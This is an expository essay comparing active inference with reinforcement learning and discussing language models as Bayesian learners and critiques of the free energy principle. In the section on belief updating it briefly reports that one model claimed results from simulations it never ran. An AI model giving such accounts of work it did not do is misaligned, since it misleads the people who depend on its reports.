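A planner that reasons over its beliefs and maximises only reward also looks at the cue in the two-door problem, because looking raises its expected reward from 0 to 3. This difference is the *value of information*, the most reward a decision maker should give up to learn something before choosing. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, takes this definition from a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard and uses it to examine the epistemic value in G.

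The two quantities can be very different. Here are four versions of the two-door problem:

| Version | Value of information | Epistemic value of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect cue, outcomes worth 3 and −3 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Cue right eight times in ten, outcomes worth 3 and −3 | 1.8 | 0.19 |
| Perfect cue, outcomes worth 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| Perfect cue, no later move | 0 | 0.69 |

The value of information depends on how much is at stake and whether the agent can act on what it learns, whereas epistemic value depends only on how far the agent expects its beliefs to change.

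In the last version the information is useless, because the agent can look at the cue but can't open a door afterwards. Suppose looking carries a penalty of 0.5. A reward maximiser does not look, since it would lose 0.5 and gain nothing. An agent that minimises G does look, because looking scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 and not looking scores 0. It would look for any penalty below 0.69.

The designer can change this by changing the scale of the rewards. If every reward and cost is multiplied by λ, Wei shows that minimising G is equivalent to maximising

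reward + (information gain) / λ

With λ = 2, looking at the cue lowers log-preference by 1, and the agent no longer looks. The same happens for any λ above 1.39. A designer who specifies preferences therefore also sets how much weight the agent gives to information, perhaps without noticing.

Giving up reward for the useless cue is a mistake if the goal is to maximise the designer's reward. But a fact may seem useless under an agent's model only because the agent plans just a few steps ahead or hasn't been told about its next task. Valuing information for its own sake protects against such gaps, though it can also distract the agent, as it did the foraging agent that stayed at one changeable food source.

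Wei traces the distraction to the shape of the objective. In an ordinary POMDP, the optimal value is a convex function of the agent's belief, so learning more never makes the agent worse off on average. The information bonus, however, is concave. It is largest when the agent is unsure and vanishes when nothing is left to learn.

Suppose a button in the two-door problem moves the food to a random side. An agent that already knows where the food is could press the button and look at the cue again, gaining another 0.69 each time. If using the button and the cue carries no penalty and the agent has spare moves, minimising G favours doing this over waiting, whereas a reward maximiser has no reason to press the button.

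### Does curiosity make up for short-sighted planning?

Wei's main result is about an agent that plans a fixed sequence of actions as if it would observe nothing along the way. The agent updates its beliefs when observations arrive, but its plans don't take this into account. If it maximises only reward, it therefore assigns no value to looking at the cue. Wei argues that adding epistemic value to the objective partly makes up for this gap in planning, so the agent behaves more like the best possible RL agent.

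The argument compares upper bounds on how much reward each planner loses relative to the best policy. Let d be the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, R the largest possible reward and I the average information gain per step under the best policy. The bounds are:

without epistemic value: A/(1 − d) + (C + 1)dRI/(1 − d)²

with epistemic value: the same, minus (C + 1)I/(1 − d)

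A measures how badly the planner misjudges the best policy's actions, and C limits how much more often the planner reaches particular situations than the best policy does.

Epistemic value lowers the upper bound on the loss, but often only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a largest reward of 3, the second term is 270(C + 1)I, and epistemic value reduces it by 10(C + 1)I, or about 4 per cent. This percentage shrinks as the agent looks further ahead. Lowering the bound also does not guarantee a lower actual loss.

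The assumptions are also demanding. The preferences must be strong enough that the reward from a new observation outweighs the resulting loss of curiosity. Wei assumes that adding epistemic value does not worsen the agent's judgement of the best policy's actions, though whether it does is part of the question. The theorem also requires an information gain of at least 2 at every step, enough to pick out one of seven or eight equally likely possibilities. The cue in the two-door problem provides 0.69, and only once. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many real problems the uncertainty disappears after a few steps, in which case the planners hardly differ.

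The RockSample experiment is better evidence for the same idea. The agent's plans could not depend on the results of its checks, and a reward for novelty compensated for this limitation.

Unlike the previous planner, sophisticated inference already works out how each observation would change the agent's later choices, so its expected reward includes the value of useful information. Epistemic value, which corrects an error in the previous planner, here adds a separate preference for information. Wei points out that this extra term stops sophisticated inference from exactly matching the best reward-maximising policy.

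### How RL agents explore

RL researchers also design agents to gather information. Many methods add some randomness to the agent's actions. Others add an *exploration bonus* to the reward, for example when the agent tries an action whose results are still uncertain or expects to gain information. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible version of the world from its beliefs and acts as if it were true, so it tries options in proportion to how likely they are to be the best.

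Da Costa and colleagues call information bonuses in RL ad hoc and say that directed exploration emerges naturally in active inference. De Vries, more careful, grants that Bayesian RL, POMDP planning and intrinsic motivation all deal with uncertainty and exploration. He says only that RL designers often add separate components for these, whereas active inference handles both in one objective.

Even this difference is smaller than it appears. Nuijten and colleagues proved that the information terms are also an addition to ordinary free energy. An RL designer has to choose the size of the bonus, and an active inference designer makes the same choice by setting λ. Active inference does provide a default, in which one unit of information is worth one unit of log-preference.

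*Information-directed sampling*, a reinforcement learning method, is another principled way to value information. It weighs the reward an action is expected to give up against what that action would reveal about which action is best. A cue that can't affect any decision reveals nothing about which action is best, so the method assigns it no value.

A designer can also make the reward depend directly on the agent's beliefs. RL researchers call the result a *ρ-POMDP* and use it for tasks such as surveying an area, where the goal is to reduce uncertainty. Wei shows that G can be written as this kind of reward, with each belief and action earning the expected log-preference plus the expected information gain.

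Many ρ-POMDPs reward the agent for being certain rather than for becoming certain. In the button example, pressing the button makes the agent less certain, and looking at the cue only restores its earlier certainty. An agent rewarded for certainty at each step would therefore not press the button.

Milosevic and colleagues tested the effect of the information term using agents with no preference for any observation, on a slippery ten-by-ten grid where one state was easily confused with its neighbours. The agent minimising G with the new algorithm explored more widely and learned an accurate model faster than two other active inference methods, while the RL agent learned almost nothing. But the RL agent had no reward to pursue and no exploration bonus, so the experiment shows the benefit of such a bonus without testing whether RL agents can have one.

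### Control as inference

One branch of RL, *control as inference*, already treats choosing actions as inference. The designer adds an imaginary observation, "the agent acted optimally", whose probability is proportional to the exponential of the reward. The agent assumes that it has made this observation and infers which actions it must have taken. The resulting policy maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's actions, so the method is also called maximum-entropy RL.

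In the two-state example, with one action leading to each state, maximum-entropy RL also produces the 80/20 split, so that behaviour is not unique to active inference. The two methods differ if there are three buttons, two leading to the first state and one to the second. Maximum-entropy RL then gives the buttons weights of 4, 4 and 1, so the agent is in the first state 89 per cent of the time. A policy that minimises risk still gives 80 per cent, because minimising risk favours variety in states, regardless of how many buttons lead to each.

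Another difference, Da Costa and colleagues write, is that control as inference, loosely speaking, minimises the risk in G but leaves out the ambiguity. In the example of the useless cue, suppose the agent could instead buy a blank card, also for 0.5. A maximum-entropy agent that can either buy or do nothing buys the cue 38 per cent of the time and would buy the blank card just as often, because its only reason for buying either is to keep its actions varied. An agent that chooses in proportion to exp(−G) also explores at random and buys the blank card 38 per cent of the time, but it buys the cue 55 per cent of the time because it seeks information as well.

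### Substance, notation and what RL can add

The table compares active inference with an RL agent that maximises reward and nothing else.

| | Active inference | Plain reward maximisation | Type of difference | What RL can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Log-preferences | Rewards | Notation | Nothing needed |
| Plans | Action sequences, or branching plans in sophisticated inference | A rule from situations to actions | Substance for fixed sequences, mostly notation for branching plans | Nothing needed |
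| Useful information | Sought through epistemic value, foresight or both | Sought through foresight, if the agent plans over its beliefs | Method of calculation | Planning over beliefs |
| Useless information | Worth paying for, up to a limit | Worth nothing | Substance | An information bonus or a belief-dependent reward |
| Variety of states | Valued, alongside the preferences | Not valued | Substance | A state-entropy term, as in a convex Markov decision process |
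| Doubling all the rewards | Can change behaviour | Changes nothing | Substance | Any bonus of fixed size has the same effect |
| Model of the world | Always present | Optional | Substance | Model-based RL |

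## Do language models maximise evidence, reward or both?

Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, which is called *pretraining*, and in later stages they often reward it for good answers. Pretraining resembles evidence maximisation but leaves out parts of Bayesian inference. The later stages resemble reinforcement learning, though one common form of reward training is itself a kind of Bayesian inference.

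### Predicting text

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that actually come next become more probable. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) states the goal as finding the single setting of the parameters θ that maximises

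Σ ln p(next token | earlier tokens, θ)

This sum, with its sign reversed, is the surprisal of the text for a fixed θ. Model evidence instead averages the text's probability over all the settings of θ that the prior allows. For the coin that landed heads, tails, heads, heads, tails, tails, heads, the best single setting gave the tosses a probability of 0.0084, while the evidence under a uniform prior was 0.0036.

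The 0.0036 is also the product of a Bayesian learner's forecasts, each made before seeing the toss:

1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 3/5 × 1/3 × 3/7 × 1/2 = 0.0036

*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) uses this identity to treat log evidence as the area under a training curve. On its first pass through the data, a language model also predicts each batch of text before training on it, so the sum of its log-probabilities over that pass corresponds to log evidence.

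*Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) interprets the same sum as the size of a compressed file. Suppose a sender and a receiver run identical training programs. The sender encodes a batch using the current model's probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it before moving to the next batch. A token with probability p adds −log p to the file's length, so the whole file is as long as the total loss plus the code for the training program. The sender never transmits the trained parameters. The correspondence holds only for the first pass over the data, because after that the model predicts text it has already trained on.

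Even on the first pass, the sum equals log evidence only if the learner keeps a distribution over its parameters, and pretraining keeps a single setting. Suppose a coin forecaster likewise kept only the setting that best fit the tosses so far. If the first toss landed heads, it would become certain of heads, and its surprisal at the first tails would be infinite. Neural networks avoid such extremes because each update changes the parameters only slightly, but they still don't average over parameter settings. The sum therefore measures how well a particular training procedure forecasts, not the evidence for the network as a Bayesian model.

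The pretraining objective also has no explicit penalty for complexity, so it contains only the accuracy part of free energy. Training does penalise some complexity indirectly. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024) considers networks that learn from examples in their input without changing their parameters. It shows that training them on next-token loss jointly reduces their errors and the complexity of what they infer from the examples. This indirect penalty does not apply to the network's own parameters.

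The omissions matter for generalisation. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out, against the criticism from Lotfi and colleagues, that high evidence comes with a statistical guarantee of good performance on new data of the same kind. But the guarantee requires correct Bayesian inference over the parameters, so it does not apply to a language model.

Finally, a model in pretraining does not choose its data. An active inference agent in the two-door problem can go and look at the cue, but pretraining is more like giving the agent other agents' records.

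### Reward as evidence

A pretrained model will continue an insult as readily as a recipe. To change this, developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They train a second model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then use its scores as rewards for the language model. They usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, so training maximises

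expected reward − β KL[new model ‖ original model]

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible result is a posterior with the original model as its prior:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the original model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² = 0.739, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.55 and 0.45. This mixture scores 0.25 on the objective. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.10, and always giving the second answer scores −0.15 because the penalty exceeds the reward. The weight β decides how far the model moves:

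| Penalty weight β | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

As β approaches zero, the second answer takes everything.

Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. If a judge always approves the second answer and approves the first with probability exp(−2), or 13.5 per cent, then learning only that an answer was approved raises the probability that it was the second from 0.10 to 0.45. Dividing the training objective by β and reversing its sign gives the formula for free energy, complexity minus accuracy, with reward divided by β as the log-likelihood. This is control as inference again, but with a pretrained model as the prior instead of an even spread over actions.

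So for this stage of training, maximising evidence and maximising reward are two descriptions of one objective. The evidence is odd, though, because the designer stipulated, rather than observed, that the model's answers were good, and chose β to set how strongly that stipulation should count.

Korbak and colleagues go further, suggesting that RL is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Models have lost fluency and variety in this way in translation, summarisation and other tasks. A method that moves the model towards a target distribution without using RL gets comparable results. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the training succeeds because it minimises the divergence, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence shows that the penalty is essential,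 but the target distribution is built from the reward, and without the reward the two answers would stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) repeats the derivation. In practice, explicit penalties make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the original. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the exact result holds for early stopping, but still describes it as a useful guide to what training does.

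The Bayesian reading also explains why the original model matters so much. If it gives an excellent answer a probability of one in a million, training with β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 can raise that probability to at most about seven in a million. With β = 0.05 it could reach 99.8 per cent, but the model would first have to produce the answer during training. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that the common forms of later training mostly make a model more likely to produce a useful output on the first try, and add little to what it could produce in many tries, as one would expect from updating a strong prior. This does not settle whether a model trained on rewards comes to seek reward itself, which is a question about safety.

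### The case against passive AI

Friston, Andy Clark and others think that neither stage of training gives language models what an organism gets from acting and sensing the results. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo and colleagues (2024) accept that brains and language models both rely on generative models. But an organism's model has to predict and control what it will sense as a result of its own actions. Each action tests the model, and they argue that genuine understanding requires this testing.

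Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, illustrates the argument with a cat. Clark often sees the cat and the furniture together, but neither causes the other, whereas treading on the cat's tail causes wailing and scratching. A creature that acts can learn this difference first-hand. A text predictor gets only "a kind of verbal fossil trail" of other people's actions and can't run experiments itself, however many it has read about. Clark adds that many of our predictions concern hunger, thirst and other bodily states, and matter to us because they keep us alive.

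The point about causes is weaker than it looks, because a language model's training text contains second-hand evidence about them. Someone with only weather records could not tell whether a falling barometer causes storms, since the two go together either way. But a language model is also trained on physics books, which explain that the barometer doesn't cause them, and on reports of many experiments. It still can't run experiments of its own during pretraining, so it can't get results that nobody has written up.

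Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply from within active inference that language models do act, because people publish their outputs, follow their plans and feed their text into other software. In the theory's terms, those outputs are the active part of a Markov blanket. However, the models lacked fast feedback from their actions, because developers trained a new model only about once a year and few of the previous model's effects reached it. Kulveit and colleagues expected the feedback loop to close through model-written text on the web, training on conversations with users, and continuous learning during use.

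In July 2026, Pezzulo restated the case with a partly different group in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026). They call training passive when someone else selects the data, and say that most training is still passive, even for robots. Many robot models start from a pretrained language model and learn to act late and briefly. Humans learn in the reverse order. They first acquire a model of cups by handling them, then attach the word "fragile" to it. The contrast is real, but whether starting with language fails has to be judged by how the robots perform, not by the order in which children learn.

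### Agents that act

Language models now act as agents that run code, search the web and control other software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses them alongside an older thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to predict the messages without ever encountering what they describe. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback about the word "delete" that the octopus never gets, which undermines the premise that such systems only receive messages.

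It does so only partly. The feedback usually arrives as more text in the model's input, and it changes the parameters only if developers train on records of what the agent did. The agent also has no body to lose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, there is no known test of whether acting changes a model's internal representations. Such a test would do the most to help settle this dispute.

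Some systems do learn from the results of their own actions, using reward. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematical system. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, written by people over many years. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, and AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

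The RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton share much of Pezzulo's diagnosis. They argue that a system trained only on human data becomes an echo chamber of what people already believe. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton want AI agents to test their own ideas this way, over streams of experience lasting months or years.

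Their remedy is *grounded reward*, which is based on the consequences of an action rather than an expert's opinion of it beforehand. A health assistant, for example, might receive reward based on the user's resting heart rate and sleep. The user could ask to get fitter, a neural network would select which signals to reward, and the user's later satisfaction would be used to correct that selection.

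Silver and Sutton also want agents to build models that predict the effects of their actions, so the two camps are closer than they may sound. But an RL agent uses its model to get more reward, whereas in active inference improving the model is part of the goal. AlphaProof is good evidence for training on reward where a checker can judge results reliably and with little effort. It tells us less about health or climate, where results may take years to appear and have many causes.

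AlphaProof's implications for the argument about understanding are less clear. It acts, and its actions test what it has learned, but it has no needs. If such testing is enough for understanding, AlphaProof already has some understanding. If understanding requires bodily stakes, no proof could count as a sign of it, and the claim that it requires them no longer predicts what AI can do.

### Do language models update beliefs by Bayes' rule?

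An agent that acts well might still handle evidence badly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this by comparing language models with an exact Bayesian calculator. They first checked whether the models' probabilities were coherent. Probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain are incoherent, because someone who held them should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that will return exactly 1. When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, most models gave incoherent probabilities in over half of the scenarios. When they asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

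The main experiment used invented worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible laboratory tests. The model received the prior and the probabilities linking classes to results. In each of six rounds, it chose a test, saw the result and stated its new beliefs. Each class in five such worlds was the correct answer in one run, making 40 runs. A second task was a game of twenty questions with 40 animals. The calculator used the model's own judgements of how likely each answer was, so this task measured consistency rather than accuracy.

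Without written reasoning, all five models tested ended up giving the truth at least 30 percentage points less probability on both tasks than a calculator that chose its own tests. Three newer models could also reason before answering, and the probabilities they gave in the protein task were then almost exactly right. Gemma 4 31B matched the calculator throughout. A harder version of the task required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the calculator too.

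The protein task supplies every probability the model needs, so it tests calculation more than judgement. Still, it shows that a language model can carry out Bayesian inference as a procedure, whether or not its training was Bayesian. Stronger models were available at the time, so the results probably understate this skill. However, an active inference agent keeps one generative model across tasks, and the contradictions between conversations suggest that a language model has no such store of beliefs. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs alongside the language model, partly so that people can inspect it.

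Other results also depend on the setting. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models update more consistently with the theorem. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in games with hidden information, models' updates moved further from Bayesian ones as play went on. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) discusses a related test, which is that a Bayesian's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. For example, the animal that gives each side a probability of 0.5 will move to 0.8 or 0.2 after the cue, which averages 0.5. Earlier experiments with simple random data found that language models fail this test.

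### Do they ask good questions?

Seeking information is a separate skill. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) turned Battleship into a cooperative task. A Captain tries to sink hidden ships and can either shoot or put a question to a Spotter, who sees the board. Compared with 42 human players, many language models asked uninformative questions, answered inaccurately and chose poor shots.

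The researchers then added Bayesian methods to the models. For Captains, this raised the expected information from a question by up to 0.227 bits, to 94.2 per cent of what was achievable given that answers can be wrong. A yes-or-no question can yield at most one bit. Spotters' accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points. In a second game, Guess Who?, the same methods raised accuracy by 28.3 to 42.4 percentage points. The expected information from a question is the epistemic value of active inference, which here was calculated outside the models.

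*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) tried to build this calculation into language models by training them to imitate a Bayesian agent that always asks the most informative question. When the researchers left one task out of the training, the skill did not carry over to that task the way Bayesian prediction had in an earlier study. The models seem to have learned good questions for particular games rather than a general habit of reducing uncertainty.

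In all these games the goal is to find the answer, so a planner that maximised only reward would ask good questions too. To test whether a language model values information for its own sake, an experimenter would have to offer it the useless cue from the two-door problem and see whether it would give up a little reward to get it.

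## Does physics imply that whatever persists gathers evidence for itself?

So far, designers have built the search for evidence into an agent, or experimenters have looked for it in one. The free energy principle is the larger claim that anything that keeps its form already behaves this way. Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* attempts "a theory of every 'thing'" and applies it at every scale from quantum to classical mechanics. The argument starts from random motion and ends with beliefs, so it needs a step that connects the two.

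### From random motion to belief

De Vries derives the principle from three assumptions. One is that the state z of a system and its surroundings changes according to

rate of change of z = f(z) + noise

where the *flow* f(z) is what the system tends to do when it is in state z.

Another is that the system has reached a steady state, so the probability p(z) of finding it in any given state no longer changes. Energy can still pass through the system. A body burns food to keep its temperature near 37 degrees, so its steady state is far from equilibrium, whereas a cup of tea that has cooled to room temperature is at equilibrium with the room.

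With these two assumptions, mathematicians can split the flow into two parts:

f(z) = (Γ + Q) ∇ ln p(z)

The symbol ∇ ln p(z) stands for the direction in which probability rises fastest, and Γ for the strength of the noise. The Γ part, called *dissipative*, pushes the system towards more probable states, which offsets the scattering caused by the noise. The Q part, called *solenoidal*, carries the system round through equally probable states, as in a heartbeat. The formula just describes a system that tends to drift back to the states it usually occupies.

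The remaining assumption is that a Markov blanket of sensory and active states separates the internal states from the external ones. Apart from circulation, the flow of the internal and active states, averaged over the external states, then reduces the surprisal of the internal and blanket states.

Surprisal here measures how rarely the system visits a state, not how improbable an observation is under an agent's model. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, connect the two by defining the generative model as the system's steady-state probabilities. Under this definition, saying that the system returns to its usual states is the same as saying that it gathers evidence for its model.

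In the last step, the theorist introduces beliefs by treating the internal states as the parameters of a probability distribution over the external states, for example the mean and spread of a bell curve. De Vries writes that this step is "not forced by the dynamics themselves". Many such readings are possible, and the designer of an artificial agent chooses which one to use.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
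| The system moves according to a flow plus noise | Assumption |
| It has a steady state | Assumption |
| The flow splits into dissipative and circulating parts | Mathematics |
| A Markov blanket separates inside from outside | Assumption |
| Internal and active states tend to reduce surprisal | Mathematics, if certain circulating flows are absent |
| Surprisal is the negative log evidence for a model | Interpretation |
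| Internal states encode beliefs about the outside | Interpretation |

### Three beads on springs

A small example makes the last steps concrete. Take three variables with bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, one outside, one in the blanket and one inside. Their *precision matrix*, the inverse of the table of their variances and covariances, is:

| | Outside | Blanket | Inside |
|---|---|---|---|
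| Outside | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Blanket | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Inside | 0 | −1 | 2 |

A zero in a precision matrix means that two variables are independent once the others are known. The outside and inside have a correlation of 1/3, which disappears once the blanket's value b is known. Each then has an expected value of b/2 and a variance of 1/2. If b is 1, both expected values are 0.5, so the inside can be read as tracking the outside.

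Let the inside value i be the mean of a belief about the outside, a bell curve with variance 1/2. The free energy of this belief is

F = (i − b/2)² + surprisal of b

The variational free energy F is lowest when i equals b/2, where the belief is the exact posterior. If the variables move without circulation and with noise of strength 1, the inside variable's flow is b − 2i, which equals the downhill slope of F. Apart from the noise, the inside variable therefore does gradient descent on F.

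The same is true of a bead on a spring. Suppose three beads sit in a row between two walls, connected by four identical springs. If thermal noise jostles them in a thick fluid, then in suitable units their positions have this precision matrix, and b − 2i is the combined pull of the two springs on the inside bead. The mathematics is symmetric here too, so the outside bead "believes" things about the inside bead in just the same way.

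The beads' motion doesn't even determine how confident the belief is. Giving the bell curve a variance of 5 instead of 1/2 adds about 3.35 to the free energy wherever the beads are, so the slope stays the same. We can therefore call the bead well calibrated or far too vague without changing any prediction about how it moves.

Supporters largely accept this. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024), in *An approach to non-equilibrium statistical physics using variational Bayesian inference*, write that coupled things model each other in a "trivial sense", because the state of one can serve as an estimate of something about the other. They call the inference "a useful explanatory fiction" that the object itself may or may not entertain. This position is reasonable, but it falls far short of a physical explanation of why creatures have beliefs.

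### The gaps that Biehl found

The early derivation also had mathematical problems. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) went through Friston's 2013 paper *Life as We Know It* line by line in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. They found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature, one requiring that inside and outside never influence each other directly, and the other that they be statistically independent given the blanket's present state.

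Neither definition implies the other. In one of Biehl and colleagues' counterexamples, which has four variables, the inside and outside do not directly influence each other, yet they still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the sensory and active values are known. The correlation remains because influences travel round the loop, and the blanket's present state no longer contains everything it passed to the two sides earlier.

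They also disproved the paper's central lemma, that the internal and active states descend a free energy. Free energy exceeds surprisal by the gap between the belief and the true posterior, so a flow that already follows the surprisal fits the lemma only if that gap doesn't change as the internal and active states move.

Adding a fourth bead shows how little this guarantees. If the beads are in the order outside, sensory, active, inside, the likely position of the outside bead depends only on the sensory bead. The gap can then stay constant only if the mean of the belief ignores the inside bead. A fixed belief that the outside bead is 100 units to the right meets this requirement as well as any other. Biehl and colleagues proved more generally that the gap can be arbitrarily large, and that for some systems no suitable belief exists.

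Replying to the first draft, Friston and colleagues accept some of the observations but deny that any of them undermines the principle. They say it applies only where restricted influences also produce a statistical blanket, a condition that early versions had not made explicit. They add that a constant gap, as with the bead's variance of 5, does no harm because it leaves the slope of the free energy unchanged, but they concede that nothing guarantees the gap will be constant.

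More importantly, they clarify that the belief depends on the average internal state for a given blanket state, not on the internal state at any moment. They compare this to averaging many recordings of a brain's response to the same stimulus.

The beads show why they need the average. Suppose you have to guess the position of the outside bead:

| Guess | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The inside bead's present position | 1.00 |
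| Always zero | 0.75 |
| The inside bead's average position given the blanket, b/2 | 0.50 |

The inside bead's actual position is a worse guide than no information. Its average position is a good guide, but anyone who can see the middle bead can work out that average, b/2, without looking at the inside bead. In the 2021 revision of their paper, Biehl and colleagues treat the newer theory as a different proposal that their proofs do not cover. They still question whether the inside, rather than the blanket, can be said to hold the belief.

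This is a serious difficulty for a theory of intelligence, because a strict blanket of this kind rules out useful memory of hidden things. A squirrel that remembers where it buried a nut has information about the outside that its present sensations and movements don't contain. Its internal states therefore still depend on the external ones even when the blanket's present state is known, so the steady-state version of the principle doesn't apply to it.

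### How many systems qualify?

Friston and colleagues' reply leaves open how common the qualifying systems are. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) looked for them among the simplest candidates, weakly coupled linear systems, whose equations can be solved by hand.

They found that few systems meet all the conditions. With very weak coupling, a statistical blanket exists approximately, but slightly stronger coupling usually creates a dependence between inside and outside. Removing the unwanted circulating flows is harder still, because the parts of the system must influence one another symmetrically. The theory forbids external states from acting directly on active ones, so symmetry means that, in the leading approximation, active states can't act directly on external ones either.

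The systems that remain are chains like the four beads, in which the outside affects the senses, the senses affect the active states, and the active states affect the inside, each with equal influence in return. A heater that warms a room without the room acting directly on the heater does not qualify. Biehl and colleagues had noticed the same chain and doubted whether one could still call its middle parts "sensory" and "active".

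Aguilera and colleagues' other objection applies even to systems that qualify. The derivation describes the average flow at a given blanket state, but its conclusion is about how the average state changes as the blanket changes. In the three-bead chain, when the middle bead is at b, the inside bead's average position is b/2, where the springs balance, so the average pull on it is zero whatever b is. Yet as the middle bead moves from 0 to 1, the inside bead's average position moves from 0 to 0.5. The average flow does not capture this tracking, which the theory was meant to explain.

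In Aguilera and colleagues' simulations, a variable that followed the average flow soon drifted away from the true variable. They compare the claim that systems minimise free energy on average to the claim that a population maximises fitness on average, which does little to predict what any one animal will do next.

In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) praise the critique's rigour and agree that it identifies an ambiguity in how the theory describes the flow of the most likely state. They disagree with other parts but say the discussion improved their understanding of the principle's scope.

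Aguilera and colleagues prove this result only for weakly coupled linear systems. They expect the problem to be worse with strong or nonlinear coupling, but leave that to future work. Even so, a theorist who wants to apply the steady-state principle to a cell or a brain now has to show that the system meets the conditions.

### Is a statistical boundary a real one?

Even where a Markov blanket exists, it may not be a physical boundary. In the medical example, suppose a patient takes two tests whose errors are unrelated. Once you know whether the patient is ill, learning one result doesn't help you predict the other. The illness is therefore a Markov blanket between the results, although it doesn't physically separate them.

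According to Pearson (2026), Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) object that writers on the free energy principle confuse the Markov blanket, a statistical tool introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with a boundary that controls how influence passes between a system and its surroundings. Pearson's paper, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, then tests the matter directly.

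John Pearson, of Los Alamos, simulated two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface. They form spots that grow, divide, compete for a chemical "food" and die. These spots look like good candidates for having Markov blankets, if any simple system does. Pearson measured the concentration of one chemical in each spot's core and in a ring just outside it, then checked whether the two concentrations were independent once the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge was known.

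In about 96,000 observations from one long run, it did not. A linear test found that the flow accounted for only 38 per cent of the variance that the inside and outside shared. A more sensitive measure, which also detects nonlinear dependence, went the wrong way:

| What is known about the edge | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of both chemicals across it | 0.130 |
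| Concentrations of both chemicals along it | 0.061 |

Pearson explains that the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. If you know that two people's ages differ by ten years, learning one age tells you a lot about the other, even if the ages are otherwise unrelated. Knowing the flow links the inside and the outside in the same way.

A band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as a spot's radius did separate the interior from what lay beyond the band. Pearson points out that this would happen in any field with short-range effects and is no evidence of inference. So the spots have blankets, but not where an observer would draw the edge, which shows that looking like an organism doesn't guarantee a blanket at the visible edge. The experiment summarised the inside and outside with single numbers and tested one chosen boundary at a time, so it doesn't rule out other divisions.

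### Blankets over time

The path-based version of the principle avoids several of these problems by requiring the blanket's whole history, rather than its present state, to separate inside from outside. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, explain that a known history acts like an external force driving two separate systems. Biehl and colleagues' four-variable counterexample then has a blanket that separates inside from outside, apart from any connection between them that existed at the start. The squirrel also meets the requirement, because its memory of the nut comes from what it sensed and did earlier.

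Beck and Ramstead say that the path-based version guarantees such blankets, but the guarantee depends on keeping sensory and active states separate. Their general equations allow inside and outside to push on the same boundary variable, as in the three-bead chain. There, a full record of the middle bead's motion gives a noisy measurement of the sum of its neighbours' positions, so if one neighbour was far to the right, the other probably wasn't. Given the record, the outer beads have a correlation of about −0.1, although they are independent given the middle bead's position at a single moment.

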